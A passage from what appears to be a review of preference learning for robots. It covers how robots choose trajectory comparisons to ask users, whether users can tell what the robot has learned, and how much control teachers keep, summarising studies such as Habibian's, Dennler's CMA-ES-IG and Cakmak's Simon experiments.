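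Mirenzi and Admoni also had 101 people teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. Participants took turns with a computer teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. In one condition, the robot showed two arrangements at the start of each of the participant's rounds and marked the one it rated higher. It chose the pair that would best correct an outdated understanding of what it had learned. The robot's final weights were more accurate than when it showed nothing (p = 0.006), but the effect was small, at 0.30 standard deviations. Participants had an assigned goal, a correct arrangement shown in a picture in front of them. The paper's analysis excludes the rounds in which the robot chose the questions, so it doesn't show whether human teachers would do better than robot-chosen questions.

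Efficient questioning is therefore a threat mainly to perceived control, and to the parts of actual control that go beyond answering honestly.

### Playing back what the robot has learned

An obvious reply to the argument is that the robot can show what it has learned by performing its current best trajectory between questions. The questions no longer have to do this, so they can be as informative as possible. Playback is close to ideal for someone who only wants the mug carried well across this table.

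Playback is less useful for predicting what the robot will do elsewhere. At the empty table, it would look the same before and after the answer that halved the weight on distance. The user would discover the change only when the boxes appeared. A robot could play back its learned behaviour in several scenes, but someone would have to choose scenes that show the differences.

Playback also doesn't help the user foresee what an answer will change. The robot could show this by playing the trajectory it would perform after each answer. This needs little extra computation with a linear reward, but the user would have to watch four trajectories per question instead of two. They might also choose between the two outcomes instead of the two trajectories in the query, which the answer model doesn't account for.

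### Feeling in control without understanding

Users may not need an accurate picture to feel in control. Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues (2026), in *Control Without Control*, analysed comments from people who had used one of two feeding robots. Both robots act on their own but respond to the user's natural behaviour, which the paper calls implicit control:

- WAFFLE uses sensors in a pair of glasses to detect chewing, talking and head movements, and offers the next bite when the user seems ready. Fifteen people without motor impairments and two with them tried it.
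- CRAFTT uses a camera to read signs of discomfort in the user's face, head movements and gaze. It adjusts how fast the arm approaches and how far from the user it stops. Twenty-six people without impairments tried it, and the researchers didn't tell them that it adapted.

People described feeling in control when the robot seemed to respond to them in 11 of 15 comments about WAFFLE's responsiveness and 13 of 15 about CRAFTT's. Many people who preferred CRAFTT to a version that didn't adapt couldn't explain why. One felt able to stop the robot by reacting, without fully understanding how this worked. Gupta and colleagues conclude that a "rough intuition" of how the robot responds may be enough for people to feel in control.

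A few WAFFLE users, however, preferred to signal for each bite by opening their mouths, because this gave them clear, direct control of the robot. Some CRAFTT users preferred the version that didn't adapt because it was more consistent. WAFFLE's mistakes, such as offering a bite too early, also made users feel less in control.

The evidence is fairly weak. The paper defines sense of control as a perception, so it can't show how much control people actually had. One researcher coded the comments for each robot, and some of the paper's authors had helped to build the robots. CRAFTT's users were asked which version they would choose and why, but not about control.

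Neither robot asked its users to compare trajectories. A feeding robot that pauses when someone starts talking lets users see the effect of their behaviour at once. But a user who answers an informative query next sees another pair of trajectories, which may look no better than the last, so it would be hard to form even a rough intuition of how the answers affect the robot.

Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, studied the related question of whether a household robot that acts on its own has to make people feel less in control. They described four versions of the same robot to 21 people, who rated how much agency they would feel with each. The table gives the average ratings predicted by the researchers' statistical model, on a scale from 1 to 5.

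| Robot | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|
| The user steers it remotely | 3.4 |
| It acts on its own after learning from the user's demonstrations | 2.5 |
| It acts on its own as the manufacturer programmed it | 1.5 |
| A hired operator steers it remotely | 1.4 |

Involving a third party, either a manufacturer or an operator, reduced participants' sense of agency more than the robot's autonomy did. Yang and colleagues conclude that a robot can act on its own and still preserve much of the user's sense of agency if the user has taught it. This is encouraging for preference learning, though 2.5 is still below the middle of the scale. Participants also wanted more direct control when more was at stake. They tended to prefer one of the autonomous robots for watering plants or fetching the mail, but overwhelmingly preferred to steer the robot themselves when the task was preparing a snack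 for a child with allergies.

Participants only read descriptions and watched a short video, so they rated what they expected to feel. All 21 were aged 18 to 34, and 18 of them were women. The description of the robot that learned from its user also said that the user could take over with a controller at any time, which may explain some of that robot's advantage. This robot learned from demonstrations, where the user decides what to show. A robot that learns from comparisons usually chooses which movements to show the user, so its users might feel less agency than these ratings suggest.

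## Whether users can tell what the robot has learned

Users may think a robot is confused when it has learned what they want, or think it is making good progress when it has learned the wrong thing. To test how well users can tell, researchers have asked them what they think the robot has learned, how much it seems to adapt to them and, less often, what it will do. These measures don't always agree. Users can feel that a robot is adapting without knowing what it has learned, and they can teach it better without feeling better informed.

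### What a question suggests about the robot

Someone who is repeatedly asked to compare two trajectories that differ in height will probably conclude that the robot doesn't know how high to carry things. Habibian and colleagues turned this idea into a model of how people interpret a robot's questions.

The model starts with what the robot has learned. The robot draws weight vectors from its belief, plans the best trajectory for each and measures each trajectory's features. The average of each feature, μ, describes how the robot would behave now, and the standard deviation, σ, describes how unsure it is about that feature. The paper combines these numbers into one list, z.

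The user can't see z and has to infer it from the questions. The model assumes that users expect a robot that has learned z to ask question Q with this probability:

P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − z‖²)

Here μ_Q and σ_Q are the average and standard deviation of the features in the question, and the squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences. In other words, users expect to see trajectories that are close to the robot's current plan and differ only in the features the robot is unsure about. They apply Bayes' rule to the last few questions to work out what the robot has probably learned.

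To keep the model simple, Habibian and colleagues assume that users treat the robot's knowledge as fixed during those few questions, so users in the model infer nothing from their own answers. This omission matters because a user who has just picked the lower trajectory five times in a row has good reason to think the robot knows they like low trajectories, whatever it shows next.

The researchers tested the model in an online survey of 50 people, who watched videos of a robot arm moving across a table. The arm had to learn how high to move, how far to stay from a ball and whether to finish above a bowl. In some videos it was unsure only about the height, and in others about both the height and the distance from the ball. After every three questions, participants rated how well the robot had learned each preference, from 1 to 5. They correctly gave lower ratings to the preferences that the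 robot was unsure about (p < 0.001).

In a follow-up survey, also of 50 people, the robot was unsure about the height and the ball. It varied either both in the same question or one at a time. Participants understood both versions about equally well (p = 0.66). Habibian and colleagues expect questions about everything at once to become harder to interpret with more than three preferences.

In both surveys, the robot used the model to choose questions that would be as easy as possible to interpret. The results show that people can interpret questions designed for this purpose, but not that they interpret ordinary questions the same way. Participants also watched someone else's robot without teaching it, so they had no answers of their own to consider.

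### Adding a term for what the question reveals

A question that shows the user what the robot knows may not help the robot learn. Habibian and colleagues give the example of a robot that is unsure how high to carry dishes. It could show one trajectory that starts low and ends high, and another that does the reverse. The user would see that the robot was unsure about height, but the answer would teach the robot nothing because both trajectories have the same average height.

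The researchers therefore combine the two aims in one selection criterion:

score = information gain + λ × probability that the user gives to the true z

The designer uses λ to set how much revealing counts. If λ is 0, the robot chooses questions by information gain alone.

The mug example shows what the extra term does. Suppose the arm can produce only trajectories whose features lie within a circle of radius 1, and the robot has narrowed the user's weights down to (0.6, 0.8) or (0, 1), which are equally likely. The best trajectory for each set of weights has features equal to those weights, so the robot would carry the mug at (0.3, 0.9) on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 for height and 0.1 for distance. Both trajectories stay far from the person, but they differ more in how low they carry the mug.

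The table compares three pairs, with β = 5 and λ = 1. To simplify the arithmetic, the "match" column uses exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − z‖²) for a single question in place of the user's full belief. A match of 1 means the pair perfectly fits what the robot has learned.

| Pair | Features of the two trajectories | Information gain (bits) | Match | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most informative | (0.95, −0.32) and (−0.95, 0.32) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
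| Most revealing | (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.2 |
| Compromise | (0.89, 0.45) and (−0.45, 0.89) | 0.54 | 0.81 | 1.4 |

In the most informative pair, one trajectory passes fairly close to the person, so a user would think the robot hadn't yet learned to keep its distance. In the compromise pair, both trajectories stay well away from the person and differ mainly in height, which is what the robot is really unsure about. The robot still gains more than two thirds as much information from this pair as it would from the most informative one.

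Once the robot is nearly certain of the weights, no question can provide much information, so the second term decides which pair of trajectories it shows. Habibian and colleagues prove that if users always pick the trajectory they prefer, the robot ends up asking questions chosen only to reveal what it has learned. A robot that uses information gain alone keeps showing mediocre trajectories.

The researchers also tested the criterion on 100 simulated users, who each answered 20 questions from a robot arm and 20 from a car. With it, the robot learned as quickly as with information gain alone, and users understood what it had learned as well as they did with questions chosen only to be revealing. With information gain alone, they understood it no better than with random questions. The simulated users interpreted questions according to the paper's own model, so the criterion was almost bound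 to help them understand, and it is more informative that it didn't slow the robot's learning.

Users in the simulation had to remember roughly three questions for their understanding to improve as the robot learned. Considering only the latest question wasn't enough.

### Do real users notice?

In the first of two in-person studies, ten people taught a Fetch arm to stack dishes, mark a target and sort objects onto shelves. They taught each task twice, answering eight questions chosen by information gain and eight chosen by the combined criterion, without knowing which was which. They found the combined criterion's questions easier to answer, more revealing and more focused on specific parts of the task (p < 0.01 for each), but saw no significant difference in the robot's final behaviour.

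The p-values make this evidence look stronger than it is, because the tests seem to count several ratings from the same person as separate data points. Participants also rated how clear the robot seemed to them, but nobody checked whether they were right about what it had learned.

One part of the questionnaire asked participants whether the robot had improved and whether it kept asking about things it should already have known. The two answers were supposed to measure the same thing, but they were barely correlated, so the researchers had to drop that part. The weak correlation is understandable, since a robot that chooses informative questions can learn quickly while appearing to ask about the same things again.

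#### The cup that the robot couldn't learn

The second study, with ten new participants, did check whether people were right about what the robot had learned. In the sorting task, the robot had to learn which cup to pick up, which shelf to put it on and whether to place it at the front or the back. The researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up, whatever the participants answered. After 12 questions, participants rated how well the robot had learned each preference, on a scale from 1 to 7.

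When the robot used information gain alone, participants rated all three preferences near the middle of the scale. They didn't recognise that it had learned their preferences for the shelf and position but not for the cup. When it used the combined criterion, they correctly rated the shelf and position as learned and the cup as not learned. The difference between the methods was significant (p < 0.001).

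This study is the best evidence that users can work out from a robot's questions what it has learned, because the researchers knew the correct answer. But the robot represented its uncertainty about the cup, so it could reveal that uncertainty by showing different cups. A robot with no feature for laptops can't represent uncertainty about them, so it has none to reveal. Its user might still notice the problem if both movements passed above the laptop, which is more likely when the movements resemble the robot's plan. The study didn't test this kind of mistake.

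#### Knowing when to stop

In the dish-stacking task, the same ten people could stop the questions whenever they thought the robot was ready, with a limit of 12. The researchers considered the robot ready once its regret fell below 0.2, which typically happened after two to four questions. With information gain alone, participants never felt confident enough to stop, so they answered all 12. With the combined criterion, they stopped after about six.

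The robot had therefore learned equally well in both cases, but users whose robot chose questions only for their informativeness couldn't tell. They answered at least eight more questions than necessary, and might have continued if the researchers had let them. Users of the combined criterion also answered a few unnecessary questions, but some caution is sensible before letting a robot handle dishes on its own.

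Ten people are enough to detect a difference this large, but too few to show how often users would stop too early. Stopping too early could be more serious than stopping late, because the robot would act on the wrong weights. The participants were also about 25 years old on average and had only a few preferences to teach. One participant changed their mind several times, so the researchers couldn't tell when the robot was ready.

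The biggest gap in the evidence is that neither study included a robot that chose its questions by information gain and also performed its current best trajectory between questions. In the first study, participants saw the learned behaviour only after answering all the questions. The results show that informative questions alone are not enough for users to tell what the robot has learned, but not that changing the questions works better than showing users what the robot would do.

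Some participants also had trouble with the questions, like the puzzled participant in the DemPref study. When one trajectory stacked the dishes correctly but at the wrong height, and the other stacked them incorrectly at the right height, they didn't know whether to judge the stacking or the height. The researchers had expected them to go by whichever mattered more to them. They now suspect that a robot should vary one preference at a time when it is asking in order to learn, but can vary several when it is showing what it has learned.

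### Showing options that get better

Dennler and colleagues designed their robot to show options that improve over time, so that users can see their answers having an effect. The robot doesn't estimate what the user thinks it has learned.

Their method, CMA-ES-IG, builds on CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), a standard search method for problems where candidates can be ranked but not scored. The search keeps a cloud of promising feature values, represented by a normal distribution. The robot groups samples from this cloud into clusters, shows the user the middle of each, and moves the cloud's centre toward the options the user ranks highly. It also stretches the cloud in directions that seem likely to lead to better options. Separately, it updates its belief about the weights, treating the ranking as a series of choices in which the user picks the best option, then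 the best of those that remain.

Plain CMA-ES leaves out the clusters and shows samples straight from the cloud. These are often so alike that users find them hard to rank.

*Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version of the method. In that version, the robot aims to show the set of samples with the highest information gain, but approximates this by choosing samples that are spread out. The newer version only forms clusters and never calculates information gain, despite the "IG" in its name. Skipping that calculation makes it faster. With four features, it takes about 4 milliseconds to choose the options, compared with about 0.4 seconds using information gain. With 32 features, it takes about 5 milliseconds, compared with about 6.3 seconds.

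In both versions, the options come from the cloud, while the robot's final behaviour comes from its belief about the weights. In the newer version, the belief doesn't affect which options the robot shows. Both the cloud and the belief learn from the same rankings, so they usually point in a similar direction, but they can differ. Users who see the options improve know that the search is going well, but not necessarily what the robot will do when it acts on the learned weights.

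#### Better options, but not always a better robot

Information gain learned the weights more accurately than CMA-ES-IG with four or eight features, but less accurately with 16 or 32. The table adds regret and the average reward of the options the robot showed, both from the same simulations, along with the figures for plain CMA-ES. All figures are averages over 30 rounds.

| Features | Reward of options: CMA-ES-IG | Plain CMA-ES | Information gain | Regret: CMA-ES-IG | Plain CMA-ES | Information gain |
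|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| 32 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 1.45 | 1.88 | 2.12 |

Most of the improvement in the options comes from the search, since plain CMA-ES does nearly as well as CMA-ES-IG. The clusters add a little because clearer differences between the options lead to fewer ranking errors.

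With four features, regret was more than twice as high under CMA-ES-IG as under information gain, a bigger difference than the gap in alignment (0.88 compared with 0.93) would suggest. Users of CMA-ES-IG would see much better options during training but, on average over the run, would have a worse robot if they stopped. This difference may not last, since Dennler and colleagues reported in 2024 that the three methods were about equally accurate after all 30 rounds unless there were many features.

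The newer paper concluded from its four further simulations that CMA-ES-IG's alignment was never more than 0.03 below that of the alternatives. However, its two sets of figures for designing a robot's voice disagree. The main results give alignments of 0.80 for CMA-ES-IG and 0.85 for information gain, a gap of 0.05 that contradicts the conclusion. The appendix gives 0.93 and 0.94, which are consistent with it.

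#### A feeling that the robot adapts

In the user study described earlier, 14 people from a university taught a robot arm and a tabletop robot, spending five minutes with each method on each robot. People in a pilot study had wanted to refer back to their favourite trajectory so far, so the researchers added a box where participants could keep it.

| Average rating | CMA-ES-IG | Plain CMA-ES | Information gain |
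|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived adaptation (0 to 8) | 5.18 | 4.69 | 4.48 |
| Ease of use (0 to 8) | 5.50 | 4.87 | 5.13 |
| Overall rank (0 is worst, 2 is best) | 1.48 | 0.89 | 0.63 |

CMA-ES-IG was significantly ahead in every comparison except ease of use, where its lead over information gain could be due to chance (p = 0.22). The 2024 paper and the newer one report the same 14 participants and the same averages, so together they count as one small study.

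The adaptation score combines four statements about whether the robot had developed its skills, changed its behaviour, become more competent and become more intelligent because of the participant. None of them is about what the robot had learned, so a participant could agree with all four without knowing whether the arm would now hand them a cup slowly or quickly.

The features in this study came from a neural network that compressed each trajectory into four or six numbers, which don't correspond to anything as simple as height or speed. That would have made it hard to ask the question that Habibian and colleagues asked about the cup. An explanation of what the robot had learned about "feature 3" would mean nothing to people, so they would have to judge the robot by its movements.

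A robot may not seem adaptive just because its options improve. In the simulations, the options from plain CMA-ES improved nearly as much as those from CMA-ES-IG, but participants rated its adaptation only slightly higher than that of information gain, not a significant difference (p = 0.80). Dennler and colleagues suggest that plain CMA-ES's options looked too similar, so people made ranking errors that sent the search in the wrong direction. This is plausible, but the study is too small to confirm it.

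It is also unclear from the study how much playback helps, because neither paper reports how often participants pressed the "View Predicted Best" button. If they used it often, seeing the robot's best guess wasn't enough to make up for poor options. If they rarely used it, the study barely tested playback, and their low use would be a reason for designers to show the best guess automatically.

Other studies have measured similar impressions. A questionnaire in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) asked whether people noticed the robot adapting to them, and *Asking Smarter Questions* asked whether participants understood the purpose of the robot's questions. Tung and colleagues asked about workload and ease. These ratings help show whether people would put up with teaching a robot, but not whether they are right about what it has learned.

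### Correcting what the user believes

A robot that plays back its best guess shows every user the same thing, whatever they already know. Mirenzi and Admoni compared this approach with one that focuses on the user's mistakes about what the robot has learned. In their main example, a robot is learning to set a table, and one teacher doesn't know that someone else has already taught it to put the mug behind the plate. The robot shows this teacher that it has learned this, so they can teach it something else.

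To do this, the robot keeps a second belief, an estimate of what the teacher thinks it knows. It updates this belief only with the lessons and messages the teacher has seen. It then looks for a message, using the marked pair of arrangements described earlier, that is consistent with what it has learned and would rule out as much as possible of the teacher's outdated picture of what the robot knows.

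In a study with 101 people, the robot's final weights were slightly more accurate when it corrected teachers in this way than when it showed them a summary of its average belief (a difference of 0.24 standard deviations, p = 0.018). The two kinds of message did not differ significantly in how much participants' own lessons reduced the robot's regret (p = 0.48). In simulations, summaries were useful with 10 features but made little or no difference with 20 or more. A summary is roughly accurate, but teachers may already know what it shows.

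Participants had to describe each message in their own words by completing the sentence "The robot believes ...", though they could answer "not sure". After each of their turns, they also rated how much the robot had learned about each object. Comparing these ratings with the robot's actual belief would show how well people understood it, but the paper doesn't report this comparison. The study therefore provides evidence that corrections help people teach slightly better, but not that corrections help them understand what the robot has learned.

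Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, found that these two effects do not always occur together. They had 30 people teach a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards into two bins. Participants ended the session when they thought the learner knew the rule, and earned a bonus if they stopped at the right moment. After each card, the learner stated what it knew or was unsure of. One version of the learner also tried to detect what the teacher wrongly believed it knew, and corrected those beliefs.

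Teachers chose more informative cards with this version and rated its feedback as more useful. But they did not feel significantly more confident that they understood what the learner had learned. The number of unnecessary cards they placed after it had learned the rule did not differ significantly either. Callaghan and colleagues conclude that people taught this learner better without necessarily being aware of it.

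The game was simple, and many participants said they couldn't tell the versions apart. But it shows why asking users how much a robot has adapted is a poor substitute for directly testing what they understand. Feedback can change how well people teach without changing how informed they feel, so a robot that makes users feel informed may not help them most.

### Can users predict what the robot will do?

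Another way to test understanding is to ask people to predict what the robot will do, then check their answers. Sanneman and Shah proposed this in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), which describes four ways to test whether someone understands a robot's reward function. In one, the person sees pairs of trajectories chosen by information gain and predicts which of each pair the robot would prefer.

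This is a clever use of such pairs, because they should separate people who understand the robot's reward function from those who have only a rough idea of it. A pair in which one trajectory is obviously better would show little, since almost everyone would predict the right answer. The paper proposes experiments but doesn't report any results.

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared several ways of explaining a reward function and used a range of tests to measure how well people understood it. The more features a reward function had, the less well people understood it and the more work they found it. Telling people about the reward function directly was effective at every level of complexity, but giving them all or nearly all of the information made the task more demanding. For complex reward functions, simplified summaries reduced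 the workload and helped people understand better than any other approach except direct information.

These results suggest that showing users the weights may be more helpful than it seems from APReL's Mountain Car example, where rescaled features made the numbers hard to interpret. A robot that considers only height and distance could tell its user which one it gives more weight, but weights on features from a neural network would not be meaningful to the user. The experiments tested how well people understood a reward function, but not whether they could predict how it would change as they taught the robot.

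Users' ratings suggest that a robot's behaviour is harder to predict than to understand. In *QuickLAP* (2025), a semi-autonomous car learned from physical corrections and comments in ordinary language. Participants rated it significantly more understandable than a car that learned from corrections alone (p = 0.023), but not significantly more predictable. The people who pushed the robot arm in the study by Losey and colleagues gave similar answers. Participants in both studies may have been better or worse at predicting than their ratings indicate.

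None of these studies asked people to predict what a single answer would change, and such a test may not exist yet. This gap is significant because some models of teaching assume that people can foresee the effects of what they teach. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019), the simulated teacher knows exactly how the robot will update its belief after each example, and is unsure only about what the robot believed at the start and which features it uses. Mirenzi and Admoni recognise that a teacher's understanding of the robot will also become inaccurate if the robot updates in a way the teacher doesn't expect, but they tested only the case in which someone else had taught the robot in the meantime.

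A test of single answers would be fairly easy to run. Take the mug example with boxes on the table, where the robot would currently carry the mug at (0.36, 0.93). The researcher shows the user the trade-off query and asks what the robot would do if they picked the low, close trajectory. The user chooses from three animations:

- The robot carries on as before, at (0.36, 0.93).
- It carries the mug lower and slightly closer to the person, at (0.68, 0.73).
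- It carries the mug much lower and much closer, at (0.91, 0.41).

The third is correct. Users who think their answer is only about height would probably choose the second, because they wouldn't expect the robot to give up so much distance. Random guesses would be right a third of the time, so a researcher could measure how much better than chance people do, and whether they improve with practice or when the robot chooses different questions. The robot can work out what it would do after each answer before it asks, so the researcher would always have the correct prediction to compare with the user's.

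## Who decides what is asked, and when

A user who could foresee the effect of every answer would still depend on the robot to ask useful questions. In most methods described so far, the robot chooses what to ask and when, so the user lacks the last of the four abilities that make up control. Some researchers have let people decide when the robot may ask, and others have let them look through the possible movements and choose which to compare.

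### Asking only when invited

In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) had 24 people teach a humanoid robot called Simon to recognise simple pictures. Each picture was one paper shape above another. The shapes came in four colours, three forms and two sizes, which made 552 pictures possible. A house, for example, was any picture with a pink triangle above a square. The teacher laid out two shapes and either told Simon whether they made a house or tested Simon by asking.

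Simon kept track of every rule that fitted the labels so far. To choose a question, it looked for the picture on which these rules disagreed most, because a label for that picture could rule out up to half of them. It then asked the teacher to swap one of the two shapes. Because it could request only one swap at a time, it sometimes needed two requests to reach a useful picture, and in those cases it learned nothing from the first label.

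Each participant taught the robot Simon in four modes, which differed only in when Simon made requests. Participants were free to ignore these requests. The table summarises their comments.

| When Simon asked | What people liked | What people disliked |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Full control | Dull, and hard to keep track of what they had covered |
| Only when the teacher said "do you have any questions?" | Natural, with control and help when they wanted it | Slower, and easy to forget to invite questions |
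| When the last label had taught it nothing, or over 80% of possible pictures would teach it nothing | Balanced and efficient | Questions seemed to come at random |
| After every label | Very easy and fast | Too many questions, and a lesser role for the teacher |

When Simon never asked questions, only six of the 24 people taught it exactly the right rule. It learned significantly better in the three modes where it did ask, with no significant differences among them. Letting people decide when Simon asked therefore reduced its accuracy little, if at all.

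The study's design weakens these comparisons. All participants first taught the robot without it asking questions, so practice may explain some of the later improvement. They also taught a different concept in each mode, and many based their difficulty ratings on how intuitive they found the concept.

Participants rated who had more control, from 1 (entirely the teacher) to 7 (entirely Simon). They felt most in control when Simon never asked questions, less when it asked only at their invitation, and less still when it chose when to ask. When it asked after every label, the average rating was 4.46, slightly on Simon's side of the midpoint and significantly higher than in any other mode. At least one participant didn't mind, calling this mode "really easy because I didn't have to think". Cakmak and colleagues see a danger in this, because a teacher who stops thinking about what the robot has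 learned can no longer offer a better example than the one it requests.

Participants also had to choose between inviting questions and letting Simon decide when to ask. Two thirds preferred to invite questions, and the rest liked having less to do. With 24 people, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time if the two modes were equally popular.

People answered the largest share of Simon's requests when it asked after every label, although the researchers had expected them to answer a larger share when it asked less often. When Simon waited, few useful pictures were left by the time it asked, so more of its requests were first steps that would teach it nothing. Participants often recognised these requests, sometimes by testing Simon on the picture, and declined them, which suggests that people tolerate frequent questions more readily than pointless ones.

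These results apply only indirectly to trajectory comparisons. Simon's teachers were teaching a rule the researchers had given them, and each label was either right or wrong. They could also show Simon an example of their own at any time, even in the mode with constant questions. A user who can only choose between two movements probably has less control than any of Simon's teachers did.

### When people don't recognise the questions

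In an earlier pilot by the same team (Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz, *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*), nine people taught Simon before it could speak. To request a small red circle, Simon pointed at the shape to replace, looked toward the small circles and lit up its ears in red. Five of the seven people who saw these gestures didn't realise that Simon was requesting particular shapes. One interpretation was that red ears meant Simon was angry.

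The two who understood taught Simon with an average accuracy of 94% in 20 minutes. The two whose robot never made requests reached 80% in 25 minutes, and the five who misunderstood reached 71% in 32 minutes. About 30% of the examples from those who misunderstood taught Simon nothing new, compared with 16% for those who received no requests. Chao and colleagues suggest that people who received no requests worked through the possibilities systematically, while those who misunderstood assumed that Simon was keeping track for them. This explanation is plausible, but the groups are far too small to confirm it.

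Participants were dissatisfied with both extremes. Both people who understood the requests wanted a more active role. One of them felt an urge to "disobey" Simon and sometimes complied out of "pity". The two who received no requests wished that Simon would ask questions, or that they could ask it what it didn't understand.

### Putting questions in an easier order

A robot can also make its questions easier to answer by changing their order. In *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning* (2019), Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki argue that the standard strategy, in which a robot always asks about whatever it is most uncertain about, can make its teacher slower or more prone to mistakes. They designed a strategy that orders questions to reduce the teacher's workload, and a hybrid that also considers the robot's uncertainty. Twenty-six people taught NAO, a small humanoid robot, which used these two strategies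 and the standard one. The hybrid was a good compromise between how well the robot learned and how much work the teacher had to do. Racca's dissertation, *Teacher-Learner Interaction for Robot Active Learning* (2020), concludes more broadly that efficient questions may not be the best ones when teachers are fallible and not always available.

A robot that chooses comparisons by information gain doesn't consider whether each question follows naturally from the last. It may ask about height, then speed, then height again. If it asks questions in batches, it fills each batch with varied questions, but once it has chosen a batch, it could sort the questions so that similar ones come together. Under the standard model, the order of the answers doesn't affect the robot's final belief about what the user wants.

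Some evidence from demonstrations suggests that making requests gradually harder helps. In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (Hou, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025), a simulated arm had to reach a goal, or push a cube to it, without hitting obstacles. The robot first asked for one complete demonstration. It then asked for others that started close to the goal and gradually farther away, so each request was similar to the last but slightly harder. In a study with 26 people, teachers spent significantly less time and made fewer failed attempts than with a robot that requested demonstrations wherever it was most uncertain.

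People who had taught the robot in this order also gave better demonstrations afterwards, when it no longer guided them, even in a task they hadn't seen before. A robot's questions can therefore prepare people to teach without its guidance. Nobody has shown this for comparisons, which have no obvious equivalent of moving the starting point away from the goal.

### Letting users browse

In all of these studies, the robot chose what to ask. *The RoSiD Tool* gives users a way to avoid this. Dennler, Delgado and colleagues (2024) built it to let people design signals for Kuri, a small wheeled robot that helps them find things in a room. Kuri uses the signals to show, for example, that it is searching or has found something. For each signal, users combine one of more than 5,000 videos for Kuri's screen with one of 867 sounds and one of 2,125 head movements.

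Users can design a signal in two ways:

- **By query:** Kuri presents three options, and the user picks the best or says that none of them will do.
- **By search:** The user scrolls through up to a hundred options, filters them by keyword and tries out any that look interesting on the robot. The tool uses the user's answers to queries to decide which options come first.

Twenty-five university students designed four signals each and could switch between the two methods whenever they liked. Most favored one method, but they differed on which. All ended up with signals they liked, and they gave the tool a median rating of 75 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. Because the rating covers the whole tool and nobody was restricted to one method, the study can't show which method produces better signals or gives people more control.

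*Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025) uses data from the same sessions. Participants spent an average of 654 seconds trying about 73 options through search, and 415 seconds answering about 15 queries. That is 9 seconds per option tried and 27 seconds per query. Each query contains three options, so participants took about the same time per option either way. They also stated a preference when they answered a query, whereas trying an option showed only that it looked interesting to them.

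#### Turning browsing into features

Browsing can still teach the robot which differences matter to people. This is useful when a designer would struggle to name the right features, as with thousands of sounds and animations. The 2025 paper's method, CLEA, learns them from what people tried and what they ignored:

1. Each time a user sees a set of options, the program sorts them into those the user tried and those they didn't.
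2. It draws two options from one group and one from the other.
3. It adjusts a neural network, which turns each option into a list of numbers, so that the two from the same group get more similar numbers than the one from the other group.
4. It repeats this for many sets and all users.

If A and P are the two options from the same group and N is the odd one out, the network's error is:

error = max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0)

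Here d is the squared distance between two options' features, and α is the margin by which N should be farther away. Suppose α is 1, the squared distance between two sounds a user tried is 1, and the squared distance from the first of them to a sound they ignored is 1.5. The error is 0.5, and training reduces it to zero by moving the ignored sound away or the other two closer together. The method also adds the error calculated with A and P swapped.

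A user may ignore an option for a trivial reason, such as not having scrolled far enough, so each example is weak evidence. To test whether the features were useful anyway, the researchers asked 42 new people to rank signals, five at a time. They compared CLEA's features with those from other neural networks, using three kinds of signal (videos, sounds and head movements) and five lengths of feature list, between 8 and 128 numbers. In 13 of the 15 combinations, a robot with some version of CLEA's features learned people's preferences best over 100 comparisons.

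Browsing data was most useful alongside other training. CLEA alone came first in only one combination, and the other 12 wins went to versions that also trained the network to reconstruct the original signal. Even the winning versions learned slowly, with average alignments between 0.18 and 0.44. Evidently, much of what people liked was still missing from the features or could not be expressed by a linear reward.

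CLEA helps with user control because people influence what the robot can learn just by looking for what they want. But the features reflect the interests of earlier users, so someone who cares about a quality that nobody else explored will still find that quality hard to teach. The features also have no names, so this user would have trouble finding out why. Dennler and colleagues add that people who already know a robot well may not browse much, and that complex movements, such as different ways of walking, would need good summaries before people could skim through them.

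### Comparing groups of movements

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that combines browsing with comparisons. It has two linked views. The overview is a ring-shaped chart of all the clips of a simulated robot, with similar clips next to each other. The user can click an inner segment to select one clip or an outer segment to select a group. The comparison view then plays two groups side by side. The user can remove clips or move them between groups before saying which group is better.

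The program derives several preferences from one answer. If one group has six clips and the other has four, it draws six pairs, with one clip from each group, so that every clip appears at least once. The researchers found that using all 24 possible pairs often left the robot stuck with mediocre behaviour.

Coloured lines on the chart show which clips the user has already compared, and grey lines suggest what to compare next. For the suggestions, the program trains three neural networks to predict the user's preferences and looks for two groups with a high score:

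score = disagreement between the groups / (size ratio × disagreement within the groups)

Disagreement is how much the three networks' predictions differ, and the size ratio is the larger group's size divided by the smaller one's. The program therefore favours two groups of similar size, with high disagreement across the groups and low disagreement within them. Users can ignore the suggestions.

The researchers left the networks' predicted rewards off the chart to avoid influencing people's answers. This limits users' control, because they can see what they have taught the robot but not what it has learned.

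#### A simulated user who knows where to look

The researchers first tested the tool with simulated users on six tasks, including driving up a hill and making a one-legged robot hop forward. One user compared pairs suggested by the computer, one compared groups suggested by the computer, and one picked its own groups. To compare results across tasks, the researchers rescaled the final rewards so that the middle half ran from 0 to 1. In a second experiment, they gave every method the same number of preferences.

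| Simulated user | Preferences supplied | Advantage over suggested pairs | Rescaled reward with equal numbers of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
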